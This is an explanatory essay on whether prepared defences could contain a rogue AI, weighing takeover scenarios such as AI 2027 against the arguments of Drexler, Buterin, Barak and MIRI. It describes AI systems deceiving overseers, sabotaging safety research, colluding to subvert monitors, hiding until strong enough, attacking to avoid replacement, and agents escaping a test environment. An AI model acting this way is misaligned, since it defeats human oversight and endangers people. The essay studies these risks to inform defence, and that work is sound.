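# Could a well-defended society contain a rogue advanced AI?

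## What takeover stories assume and what containment would mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize control of the world from humanity by killing people, subduing them, or gathering so much power that human decisions stop mattering. People who study the risk often reason with takeover stories, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI could do it. Each story centres on a rogue AI, a system that pursues its own ends against the will of the people responsible for it and resists attempts to stop it.

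Most takeover stories set a very capable AI against a world with roughly today's defences. In them, doctors notice a new disease when patients fall ill, nobody looks for microscopic machines, and the defenders have no AI as capable as the rogue one. Some writers think a better-defended society could contain a rogue AI, some think it would still lose, and some think it could win only through sweeping surveillance or force. Containment here means noticing a rogue AI, denying it the means to do decisive harm, and regaining control of it. A defence matters to this dispute only if it blocks a step that a takeover needs, so it makes sense to start with the stories.

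### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* is unusually detailed for a well-known takeover story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They meant it as a loose forecast. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They thought progress from there to AI that surpasses people at everything could be up to five times slower or faster than they depict.

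The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors trail it by three to nine months. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4, each of which is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly fifty times as fast. Agent-4 is not aligned, meaning that its overseers cannot rely on it to do what they intend, including when nobody is watching. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks but could test honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so the model did not become reliably honest.

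OpenBrain uses copies of an older model, Agent-3, to check every line of code. They find that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when there is noise in its workings, as if it had been spending effort on quiet sabotage. Probes of its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover. Someone leaks the safety team's memo to the press. A committee of company and government officials then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, since the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The short summary of *AI 2027* also attributes the decision to self-interest, since the people deciding stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down.

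Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of following the company's written rules. OpenBrain sets Agents 2, 3 and 4 to monitor the new model, but Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete by then and Agent-4 is working with Agent-5. Secret cooperation between AI systems against the people who rely on them to check one another is usually called collusion. Agent-5 could attempt an open coup at the end of 2027, but it holds back because humans could probably still switch it off. Meanwhile, it builds influence through lobbying and very good advice.

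During 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments open special economic zones where AI plans production and officials waive the usual rules. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which each country will replace its AI with Consensus-1, a successor the two AIs design together. International monitors watch the replacement, but Consensus-1 carries the goals of both AIs, so the treaty combines two rogue AIs into one that has no rival.

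Consensus-1 starts killing people only after factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, then spread for about three months across the land around human settlements. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones hunt down the survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

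The world in this scenario has AI monitors, an agreed emergency shutdown system for datacentres, treaty inspectors, missile interceptors, and bird-sized drones that hunt insect-sized ones. But nearly all of these defences depend on the AI they would have to stop. Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system, the generals have accepted weapons with no human in the loop, and officials almost always follow the AI's recommendations. The ending also assumes that a dozen pathogens spread through nearly the whole population without anyone raising an alarm, and that no AI loyal to people is strong enough to matter. Kokotajlo (2025) says in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in this ending humanity never learns to make AI loyal to anyone, and that a small group that worked it out in 2028 would be too late.

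### Nanotechnology strikes and an army of copies

Older stories are shorter and leave the defenders less to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told one in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It opens in a recognisable world. In the extract *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, AI spreads into cars, household robots and military vehicles, a driverless truck crashes, a drone fires on civilians, and the public argues about tighter oversight. Later one system becomes able to improve itself and gains what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), by the AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky, summarises these powers, which include hacking, manipulating people, making money, and inventing weapons that are quick and cheap to build yet strong enough to overpower armies. The AI also plans well enough to avoid any attempt that humans might detect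 and stop. It strikes using nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of molecules. Reason's review of the book, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, points out that the AI need not target people, because covering the planet with solar panels would make it uninhabitable anyway.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives 43 reasons to expect disaster in *AGI ruin*, his "List of Lethalities". He argues that an AI would not stop at human ability and could bypass human infrastructure on its way to overwhelming power. His example is a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself, using sunlight for energy and air for raw material. In an earlier version, the AI gets its first components by emailing orders to commercial laboratories. The essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* notes that Yudkowsky presents this scenario as a "lower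 bound" on what a superintelligence could do, so refuting the particular machine would not by itself refute his argument.

Both nanotechnology stories assume that nobody is looking for such machines, that no AI of similar strength works for the defenders, and that the first warning is the attack itself. Yudkowsky's version also assumes that laboratories will fill an order without recognising its purpose. The stories also rest on a premise about intelligence that the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes in a review quoted by the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*. Bostrom reasons from the great power that humans gained from a modest increase in brain size. Davis replies that much larger increases earlier in evolution brought no such power. If he is right, an AI far cleverer than its guards might still need laboratories, materials and time, all of which guards can monitor.

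Karnofsky drops the superpowers and supposes AI that can do everything a person working remotely can do, but nothing more. Training a model takes far more computation than running one. He assumes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run a single copy, so the computation used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the model could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

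These AIs need somewhere safe from shutdown, which Karnofsky calls a headquarters. They might recruit human allies through bribery, threats or honest promises, and have them rent servers and property in their own names, so that the authorities see only a business. Or they might stay on a company's servers and fake the signs of ordinary work. They mostly behave until there are enough of them to take over, and the few that misbehave early do not cause enough alarm for anyone to stop the rest. From the headquarters they develop weapons, build robots and break into other people's computers. Karnofsky thinks keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger. He describes that world with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks," because a single escaped copy could multiply on any hardware it bought or broke into.

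Karnofsky assumes familiar defences: flawed computer security, police who respect private property, and the option of unplugging a server once somebody knows which one. Many companies and governments would have AI of their own, but he gives this little weight because he stipulates that the AIs are willing to coordinate with each other against people. He sets aside why AIs would form such goals and asks only who would win if they did. His arithmetic shows how dangerous a united population of AIs would be, but leaves open whether defenders could keep some of the AIs on their side.

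### Four tasks and three bars

Containment consists of noticing, denying, responding and recovering. Noticing means learning that an AI has gone rogue, or that an attack has begun, while there is still time to act. Denying means keeping the AI away from whatever would make its attack decisive, such as computing power, factories, weapons and laboratory services. Denial has to work before anyone knows there is an enemy, as it briefly does in *AI 2027*, where the threat of being shut down restrains Agent-5 in 2027. Responding covers what people do after the alarm is raised, from shutting down datacentres to isolating the sick. Recovering means finding the remaining copies, cleaning the systems they entered and putting people back in charge of those systems. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff noticed the danger from Agent-4 in time to act,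 but the committee voted to keep it running.

How well society's defences must work depends on what counts as containment. The lowest standard is that no single strike kills everyone. A higher one is that the AI does not win control, and the highest is that people regain control of the AI. In MIRI's copy of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept something close to the lowest standard, a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, though he is writing about the AI's aims and not about society's defences.

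Takeover stories end in massacre, so it is easy to miss that humans could survive and still lose control. AI 2027 dates the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control to December 2027, two and a half years before the pathogens arrive. A perfect defence against disease in 2030 would have saved billions of lives, but Consensus-1 would still have controlled the factories, the weapons and the governments. There could also be something like a stalemate, in which humans neither keep control of the AI nor regain it. Karnofsky imagines an AI headquarters with enough weapons and human allies that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now. Humans would still rule most of the world, but the rogue AI would remain at large.

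Writers who disagree about containment sometimes have different standards for success. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in his critique of *AI 2027* that there is value in meeting a bar "much lower than clean victory". Kokotajlo conceded in reply that a takeover would probably look more like a messy war than a clean strike with a bioweapon. He still expected humanity to lose that war if a deceptive superintelligence already had the trust of its maker and the American government.

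### Balance and lead

Arguments about the odds often refer to the offence-defence balance, which is whether attacking or protecting is easier in a given domain at equal effort. Kokotajlo gives the example of murder. Killing an unprotected person is easy and armouring everybody at all times is not feasible, so societies rely on police to catch murderers. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt the wolves, and Kokotajlo agrees that this is preferable where it can be done. The balance may well differ between germs, computers and drones, so a single verdict for all of them would not mean much.

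A lead is how far ahead in time the strongest AI is of the AI available to defenders. Suppose burglars learn to open a common make of lock six months before its manufacturer discovers the flaw. Their lead is six months, but households stay vulnerable for longer because somebody still has to design a better lock and fit it to every door. With AI, how much a lead matters also depends on how fast the leader is progressing. With Agent-4, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month lead would equal eight or nine years of progress at the ordinary rate, if that pace lasted. Kokotajlo guesses that six months is probably too much for defenders to make up. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an aligned AI.

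### The defences in question

The four additions to today's world under discussion overlap with defensive acceleration (d/acc), Buterin's programme of speeding up technologies that protect more than they threaten.

- **Trusted weaker AI** is less capable than the rogue, but defenders have good reason to believe it will not act against them. It could review a stronger system's work, search for intrusions and help to run the other defences.
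- **Pathogen sensors** serve biosurveillance, the routine testing of people, air or wastewater to notice outbreaks early. Some would use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can find unknown organisms as well as known ones. An early alarm gives people time to push down the reproduction number (R), the average number of people each infected person infects. Below 1, an outbreak shrinks.
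- **A monitoring fleet** is a large set of drones, aircraft, cameras or other sensors that watches territory and reports unusual activity, such as a factory nobody can account for.
- **Nanotechnology detection** would look for hostile replicators before they had multiplied too far to stop.

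## The view that a prepared society could contain a rogue AI

People who think a prepared society could contain a rogue AI usually argue that it would have to act in a world that already had AI of similar ability, much of it working for the defenders. They don't usually claim that humans could outwit it on their own. An AI that could conquer today's world might then be more like a dangerous criminal or a hostile small state. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak and Buterin each reach this conclusion by a different argument, and all three attach conditions to it.

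### Drexler's prepared world

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from the jobs people want AI to do, such as translating text, designing spacecraft and doing medical research, and calls the systems that do them services. A translation service could draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry or history to get the words right and still have no plans for the world beyond the text. AI research also breaks down into smaller tasks, so services could take over more and more of it without anyone building an agent that rewrites itself. Eventually, people would have a collection of services that could do, or learn to do, anything a superintelligent agent could.

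If this is right, the services will come, or readily could come, before anyone builds a dangerous agent with the same technology. By then people can use the services to analyse an agent's design, monitor its behaviour and predict which of its actions humans would object to. Drexler also doubts that any one system would be more capable than all the other AI in the world. Developers can run many copies of a successful design, train them on different data and set some of them to check the others.

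Bostrom gives his superintelligence "cognitive superpowers", each of which requires an ability in some area that substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler points out that whether an AI has a superpower therefore depends on what others can do as well as on the AI itself. He uses "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards. An AI that could break into any computer running today would have a supercapability, but it would have the hacking superpower only if nobody else had already used a similar AI to find and repair the flaws.

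In Drexler's scheme, preparation begins before any rogue AI exists, with some AI services designing attacks and others designing defences, largely in simulation. Drexler would make the simulations generous to the attackers but give the defenders far more resources, since he expects a civilisation to be able to spend enormous sums on its own survival. Defenders then build the defences that the simulations show are needed, with a wide margin for error. They also monitor the physical world closely enough to establish an upper limit on what any untrusted actor could do, and they intervene when that limit gets too high.

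Defenders following this plan could avoid the hard problem of working out an AI's goals, but they would have to do a lot of monitoring to know roughly what factories, laboratories and machines it could command. Drexler accepts that crude security measures might require strong interventions or tight limits on people's physical resources. He presumes that well-designed measures could be milder, though he does not show how mild.

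The plan also needs a period in which defenders can prepare unopposed. Drexler concedes that very fast progress, driven by tools that one group keeps to itself, could open wide gaps between competitors. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain opens such a gap when it puts Agent-4 to work on its own research. Drexler also concedes that people could use AI services to build dangerous agents or to do harm directly, and he leaves open how rival powers would come to accept an impartial security system. He shows that a superintelligent agent would not necessarily be able to take over, but not that the world is on course to be ready for one.

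In 2023, Drexler thought the world still resembled the one his report had described, because people were using general models for bounded jobs such as translating, summarising and writing code. But he had argued that a single general system would be more complicated to build than a set of focused ones, and language models significantly weakened that argument. General agents now looked easier to develop than he had thought, and he expected people to build them even though he saw little need for them. This matters for containment because the prepared world depends on a gap between the arrival of services and that of agents. If one model can both provide services and act as an agent, the gap may be very short.

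Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* focuses more on how people organise AI. Competing models propose plans and criticise each other's proposals, people choose a plan, and specialised systems with limited authority and fixed budgets each carry out part of it. Human institutions already work this way, which lets them send spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands the whole project. Drexler argues that this structure could give trustworthy results even if some components were unreliable, as long as their opposing roles kept them from colluding. Defenders could then use very powerful AI to build defences without first proving that it was aligned.

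The same essay addresses the political questions that the 2019 report left open. Drexler thinks AI could make everyone so much richer that getting a bigger share would matter less than avoiding the loss of everything. He also thinks AI could build defensive systems very quickly, and that rivals could inspect them to confirm they were only defensive. He does not expect governments to adopt this plan soon, so he wants analysts to work it out now and have it ready if leaders change their minds. That is a sensible way to prepare for a reluctant government, but it means the defences would be built late and in a hurry. The plan would then rely on the same rapid growth in AI ability that makes a rogue AI dangerous.

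### Buterin's objection to a one-sided story

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, asks what everyone else is doing while the scenario's AIs, Agent-5 and Consensus-1, become so powerful. Even in the bad ending, people could cure cancer and ageing and upload their minds to computers by 2029, yet in mid-2030 they still face new pathogens with roughly the defences of 2025. Buterin thinks that cleaner air, constant testing and stronger immune protection could stop most outbreaks from spreading, and that such an advanced world would already have adopted these measures. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

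This argument is hard to answer as a criticism of the story's consistency, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Buterin admits that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy on a short timeline in the real world, and he says his arguments get stronger the longer advanced AI takes to arrive. In addition, the second-strongest AI helps only if it works for people, and the Chinese system in *AI 2027* does not.

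Buterin does not claim that his measures would defeat an AI in every circumstance. He says that their success depends on three preconditions:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, including protection against germs and drones, and they are not all puppets of the leading AI.
- The leading AI cannot hack the defences of every country or city and disable them all immediately.
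- The leading AI does not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to work on defence.

He thinks local control of physical security is possible but not assured. Some police forces already answer to a strong national command while others are local, and he expects AI to make it necessary to rebuild physical security everywhere. Governments could get lazy and all depend on a single supplier, or they could choose locally developed and open-source technology. He says he is more optimistic about hacking than most experts, because he expects software developers with good AI to find their own bugs before attackers do.

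An AI could defeat a defence by persuading people to give it up. It might convince them that they do not need protection, or that anyone who builds it is a criminal. To counter this, Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal only to them, and he wants people to get their information from many separate places. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have an adviser only slightly less capable than the persuader. Small precedents include Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's own phone.

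He doubts that everybody could have such an adviser within a few years. But in *AI 2027* the important events happen within a single election cycle, so it might be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the decisions. In his experience, many of them are already comfortable consulting several AIs. Consulting several would help against an adviser like Agent-5 only if the other AIs gave independent advice.

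In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 has so much influence over officials and generals by 2028 that the preconditions on local security and independent information no longer hold. Buterin could therefore agree that humanity loses from that point, but he disputes that society is bound to reach it. He compares the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else to a knob that people can still turn.

Buterin prefers protecting targets to hunting attackers, partly because hunting every possible attacker takes an authority that watches everyone, and a powerful AI could take over that authority and turn its tools against people. A defense such as an air filter would be much less useful to an AI that captured it. He adds that a single authority watching everyone is unworkable in a world where no one power dominates.

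His advice to governments follows from the same reasoning. Many people in AI safety hope that a responsible company will reach superintelligence first, but Buterin thinks this could leave everyone unprotected if that company's AI turned out to be rogue. He would spread AI abilities widely enough to keep a balance of power. He would also slow the development of the most advanced AI, probably through a treaty on advanced hardware, without a military exemption. Careless and malicious people would get AI abilities too, so spreading them makes society safer only if defending is not much harder than attacking in the areas that matter most.

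### Barak's comparison of forces

Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, says the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea has more than 50 nuclear bombs and probably chemical and biological weapons too. If it had existed 200 years ago with those weapons, it might have ruled the world. Today it is isolated and ranks 178th in economic output per person. Barak accepts that a hostile superintelligence with no equals would doom humanity. But he expects many actors to have superintelligent AI, and he thinks the balance between aligned and unaligned systems would then decide the outcome.

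As a first approximation, Barak measures intelligence in computing power. Some of it goes to attackers, some to defenders and the rest to ordinary business. The world stays fairly orderly now because police forces, armies and other protective services have far more resources than criminals, terrorists and rogue states. AI would multiply what each side can do with its resources. If it helped attackers more than defenders, the defenders would need a larger share to stay safe, but he argues that the attackers' advantage would be finite.

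Whether defenders can succeed depends on the size of that advantage. Suppose attackers control 1% of the world's computing power. If blocking each unit of attack takes 20 units of defence, defenders need 20% of the total, which would be very expensive but possible. If it takes 100 units, they need all of it, which is impossible because the attackers hold 1%. Barak wants developers to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to safety research, monitoring and mitigation at all times, but he does not say how high.

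He has two reasons for thinking that defenders could muster the resources they need. The first is that killing a thousand people in a single attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones, so he expects the difficulty to rise steeply for the largest attacks. The second is that a lack of intelligence may not be what limits attackers. In his view, better intelligence would often have helped the defenders more in cases such as Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001. It might even have deterred the attackers, since the results often did not serve their aims. This history is weak evidence about AI. Terrorists may gain little from killing more people, so the rarity of huge attacks may not show how difficult they are.

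Barak also rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that at some level of technology civilisation will be devastated by default. As long as aligned superintelligent systems dominate, he expects them to discover each dangerous technology first and give people time to prepare. He adds that COVID-19 showed governments can mobilise quickly and impose harsh restrictions when they have to.

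Aligned AI might also leave a rogue AI less room to grow. Escaped copies like those in Karnofsky's story would multiply most easily where few others had noticed the same ways to get money and hardware. If trusted AI already did most of the profitable work, used most of the hardware and had fixed most of the flaws a rogue could exploit, the rogue would have to compete for everything it needed. It could still grow, but it would be harder for it to become dominant suddenly.

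Some AI safety researchers think that Barak underestimates how lopsided the contest could become. Defenders would need to develop a separate defence against every dangerous technology in time. Deflecting an asteroid is possible in principle, but no number of people could have done it in 1825. The usual example from biology is mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might not cope with. Barak thinks that 5,000 biologists preparing defences would have a good chance against 50 trying to cause harm. His critics suspect that even 5,000 would be too few, partly because medicines that protected people would do nothing for most plants. Others doubt that 50 experts could make such an organism at all.

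Barak may be right that extinction would be extremely hard to achieve, but avoiding extinction is only the lowest standard of containment. If nine in ten people died, the survivors might be unable to keep up with an AI that still had its factories.

Aligned AI also might not hold most of the computing power. Companies that take care over alignment might fall behind those that do not. Barak replies that customers want AI that does what they ask, so companies have a commercial reason to get alignment right. That incentive should work for faults that customers can see. But Agent-4 is extremely useful to OpenBrain, and its hidden disloyalty does the company no harm until it is too late. Copies of one leading model could also share a fault, so much of the world's AI might be misaligned at once. Barak says that he is imagining something like the United States facing North Korea, and that his argument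 would not cover two sides as evenly matched as the United States and Russia are in nuclear weapons.

### When the risk of failure deters an attack

Defences that work only some of the time could still prevent an attack. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would strongly discourage an AI already in a powerful position from attacking. Simple arithmetic shows when this is likely to be true.

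Suppose an AI values a successful attack at G, waiting at W and a failed attack at L. If it thinks its chance of success is *p*, then an attack is worth *p*G + (1 − *p*)L to it on average. That is better than waiting only if

*p* > (W − L) / (G − L).

Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the AI (G) and a failed one is worth 0 (L). An AI that already has great influence over governments and industry might value waiting at 90, so it would attack only if its chance of success was above 90%. Against an undefended world it might be 99% sure of winning, so it would attack. If defences cut its chance to 80%, an attack would be worth 80 and it would do better to wait. The defences would deter the AI even though an attack would still succeed four times out of five.

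An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month might value waiting at only 2, so it would attack if it had more than a 2% chance of success. Cutting that chance from 99% to 80%, or even to 10%, would not change its decision.

| What the AI expects if it waits | Value of waiting (W) | At a 99% chance of success | At 80% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To keep a powerful position | 90 | Attacks | Waits | Waits |
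| Roughly even odds of keeping its position | 50 | Attacks | Attacks | Waits |
| To be replaced soon | 2 | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Barten and Martin (2025) give this as one reason to expect early and reckless attacks. An AI that wants to survive may prefer an attack that will probably fail to certain deletion, and they credit the philosopher Toby Ord with a similar point about models that expect to be replaced within months. They add that an AI could be overconfident or misunderstand its situation. The *p* in the formula is the AI's own estimate, so even an effective defence cannot deter an AI that does not know about it.

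Attacks of this kind would often come from AIs too weak to win, so defenders would have a chance to learn from them. Drexler expects small failures in AI to come before large ones, much as small aircraft crashed before large ones. But an AI facing replacement is not always desperate. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve it, so it loses very little by giving way to its successor and can be patient.

Deterrence also weakens if the AI expects to recover from a failed attack. In the messy war that Kokotajlo expects, an AI might value a failed first strike at 80, because it would still expect to win later. If waiting is worth 90, it would attack whenever its chance of success was above 50%, so the defences that cut its chance to 80% would no longer deter it. For Buterin's deterrent to work, the survivors of a failed attack need some way to hurt the AI badly, such as shutting down the datacentres it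 runs on.

A patient AI may only be waiting for better odds, as Agent-5 is in the scenario *AI 2027*. The delay helps defenders only if they use it to find the AI or strengthen their position, and doing so openly could prompt an attack. Suppose an AI values success at 100 and failure at 0. If an attack has a 60% chance of success, it is worth 60 to the AI, which stays quiet because it values waiting at 70. If the AI learns that new monitoring will probably expose it within a year, the value of waiting might fall to 40, and it would do better to attack at once. The period when defences are half built could therefore be especially dangerous.

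In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler calls nuclear deterrence fragile and warns that it can fail catastrophically. He prefers defences strong enough to make attacking pointless. Against a rogue AI, that would mean making its chance of success so low that it would see no point in trying, even if it were about to lose everything.

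## The view that the defences would fail against a stronger AI

In his July 2025 replies to Buterin, Kokotajlo grants that careful preparation could foil any particular attack a rogue AI might choose, including a bioweapon. He also grants that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could put the countermeasures in place quickly enough. He still expects the defences to fail, because he doubts that such a company would exist by the time people needed one.

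Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI also expect an AI much cleverer than people to attack in a way that nobody has thought to defend against, so the defences could fail even if people have built all of them.

### Who would build the defences

Buterin expects the second-strongest AI to build the defences, but Kokotajlo doubts that it would be on humanity's side. *AI 2027* does not say what becomes of OpenBrain's American competitors in the race ending, but Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies and their AIs spending 2028 buying smaller rivals, forming partnerships with them or driving them out of business. The new technologies of 2028 and 2029 would then come almost entirely from the AIs of OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. If those AIs made a deal with each other, they could shut out everyone else.

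Buterin finds it implausible that a world that had cured ageing would lack a wearable device to make and inject treatments for new infections. Kokotajlo would agree if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones. Without one, only the AIs that people needed protection from could develop the device. He has a similar objection to giving officials a trustworthy AI adviser. Only DeepCent might have an AI close enough to OpenBrain's in ability, and that AI is misaligned too, because DeepCent raced just as hard. American leaders would not trust a Chinese adviser anyway, and he thinks they would be right.

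People might become suspicious if their AI never produced the defences that mattered. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, the researcher Tom Davidson suggested a test. OpenBrain's staff, who do not want to die, could ask an early model and a group of human experts to each list the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts listed a great idea that the model had missed, the model might be holding back, and OpenBrain could train it to stop. Davidson thought OpenBrain was unlikely to do this, and he was unsure how much it would help.

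Kokotajlo answered by comparing the rogue AI to OpenAI. In his view, leaders who cared a lot about preventing concentration of power would fund better ways to govern their company and lobby for rules that bound every company. He says OpenAI does not do this, but few people take it as proof of bad intentions, since there is no strong consensus that it should. A rogue AI could likewise fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and leave out the few that would stop it. Some employees would conclude that it was evil, but they would struggle to convince enough of the others.

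Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought this comparison understated the power OpenBrain's staff had over their AI. He thought it was closer to the power the American government and most of civil society together would have to change OpenAI than to the little that a few non-profits could do. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different at a company where everybody wanted the defences and distrusted the AI, but he was imagining leaders who trusted it and worried instead about competitors, terrorists and China.

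His forecast therefore depends heavily on when people become suspicious. Davidson's test would be most useful early on, while human experts can still think of most of the good ideas themselves. By the time of Agent-5, the experts might not be able to tell a bad defence from a good one.

### Surviving the first strike and losing the war

Kokotajlo agrees that Buterin's defences could prevent a single strike from wiping out humanity if Buterin's preconditions held, but he does not think they could stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed.

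In his example, France's power grid and computer networks can withstand hacking by a superintelligence, but France still has to beat Consensus-1's army, a huge force of robots and drones from factories in the United States and China. Those are by far the world's largest economies, and in the story AI is expanding their industry at an extraordinary rate. If the two sides began with equal forces, and Consensus-1's doubled every six months while France's doubled every year, Consensus-1's would be eight times as large after three years. In the story, Consensus-1 would also start with a much larger force.

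In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo described how such a build-up might happen. A company with a superintelligence would buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert the factories to make robots. At first it would also hire millions of people, and the AI would watch unskilled workers through their phones and coach them through each step. He thinks this could go about five times as fast as America's industrial mobilisation in the Second World War.

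Growth would speed up again once robots did most of the work. For an upper bound on the growth rate, he points to grass, which doubles every few weeks with only sunlight and a little water, and algae, which double in hours. These examples show that such growth is physically possible for living things, but they are poor evidence about how soon anyone could build factories that grow as fast, since grass does not need computer chips or machine tools. Still, Consensus-1 could outproduce France even if it grew more slowly than grass.

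France's threat to use its nuclear weapons might deter an invasion if the weapons could reach Consensus-1's datacentres and factories, but the missile interceptors in *AI 2027* would make that threat less credible. France would have a much better chance if the robot army were never built, which would require the United States and China to keep control of their own factories and armed forces.

Finnveden pointed out that if local authorities ran physical security, as Buterin's precondition requires, Consensus-1 might not control a single army even within the United States. He doubted that police forces could compete with the national military, but he thought the government might buy military AI from several companies, so that different units ran on different systems. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build up forces that would still work if all of OpenBrain's AIs were found to be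 misaligned. He expected it not to, because doing so would slow it down in the race with China. Officials had also decided in late 2027 that the AI was aligned, and had since seen only evidence that seemed to confirm it. An AI with superhuman political skill would also be steering the government's choices about what to buy and from whom.

Several suppliers would also be little help if their AIs cooperated against people, as Finnveden feared.

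### The argument from unknown strategies

Buterin examined germs, hacking and persuasion in turn and argued that none of them would guarantee an AI's victory. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher who commented on Kokotajlo's post, objected that a superintelligence would probably have a better method than any that people can think of. Another commenter said that *AI 2027* features bioweapons because they are easy to imagine, and that identifying the most likely method would require its writers to think like a superintelligence.

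Yudkowsky has long made this argument with Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI and co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's researchers compare superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. A beginner who plays Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can be confident of losing. The researchers think the real world would be harder to defend than a chessboard, because it allows many more moves. People could anticipate a hundred new methods of attack and still miss most of the possible ones. The AI could also prepare several attacks at once, and only one would have to work.

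MIRI's researchers imagine the AI as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. At that speed, one week contains about 200 years of thought. The researchers therefore expect a conflict between the AI and humanity to resemble a modern army fighting one from the 11th century. A medieval commander could have prepared for stronger armour or taller siege towers, but he would not have known to prepare for aircraft.

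Having many options would help an attacker. If society's defences stop any one attack 99% of the time, an AI that tries ten independent attacks has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If it tries 100, the chance is about 63%.

But real attacks would not be independent, because nearly all of them would need computers to run the AI and people or machines to act for it in the physical world. Defenders who denied it those things would obstruct even attacks they had never imagined. Each attempt would also risk discovery, so preparing 100 attacks might be riskier than preparing one. MIRI's researchers expect the AI to avoid this problem by making itself undetectable or indispensable until it can strike decisively. Kokotajlo's concern would then apply, because users would willingly let an indispensable AI have computers and factories.

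The argument from unknown strategies is difficult to test. People who accept it can predict that the defenders will lose, but not how, or what the defenders will notice beforehand. However many attacks Buterin finds a defence against, he could have missed another. The argument may still be right, but the main reason to believe it is the comparison with chess.

People can be confident that Stockfish will beat a beginner because it has won so many games from equal starting positions. If it started with only a king and a few pawns, a beginner might well beat it, however brilliantly it played. A rogue AI might begin with one company's servers while its opponents held nearly all of the world's factories, weapons and territory. So MIRI's argument needs a further premise about how much cleverness it takes to overcome a large disadvantage, and nobody has good evidence about that.

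In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded later that month, Kokotajlo treats this as a real example of loss of control. The agents exploited software flaws that the defenders did not know about, but breaking into computers is a familiar kind of attack, and people had already seen each of the abilities involved separately. Because the incident shows that a familiar kind of attack can still surprise defenders, it supports MIRI's warning about surprise more than its comparison with medieval soldiers. The AI involved was also far short of a superintelligence.

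### Limits on what thinking can achieve

Building an unknown weapon would still require materials, energy and a place to work. The weapon would probably need testing too, and greater intelligence does not make most physical tests run faster.

Suppose a new weapon takes 20 rounds of development, each with four weeks of thought and two weeks of laboratory work. People would need 120 weeks. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast could do each round's thinking in about four minutes, but the laboratory work would still take 40 weeks in total, so the AI would finish only about three times as fast as people.

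MIRI's researchers accept the general point. They compare it to a car 100 times as fast, which would not make a trip to the shops 100 times as quick because of traffic and the time spent in the store. But they reply that good thinkers can manage with fewer tests. Designers of space probes, for instance, plan carefully and run simulations because real trials are slow and expensive. If an AI did the same and needed four rounds instead of 20, it could finish in about eight weeks. MIRI's researchers also expect it to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, since experiments on small things can be done more quickly.

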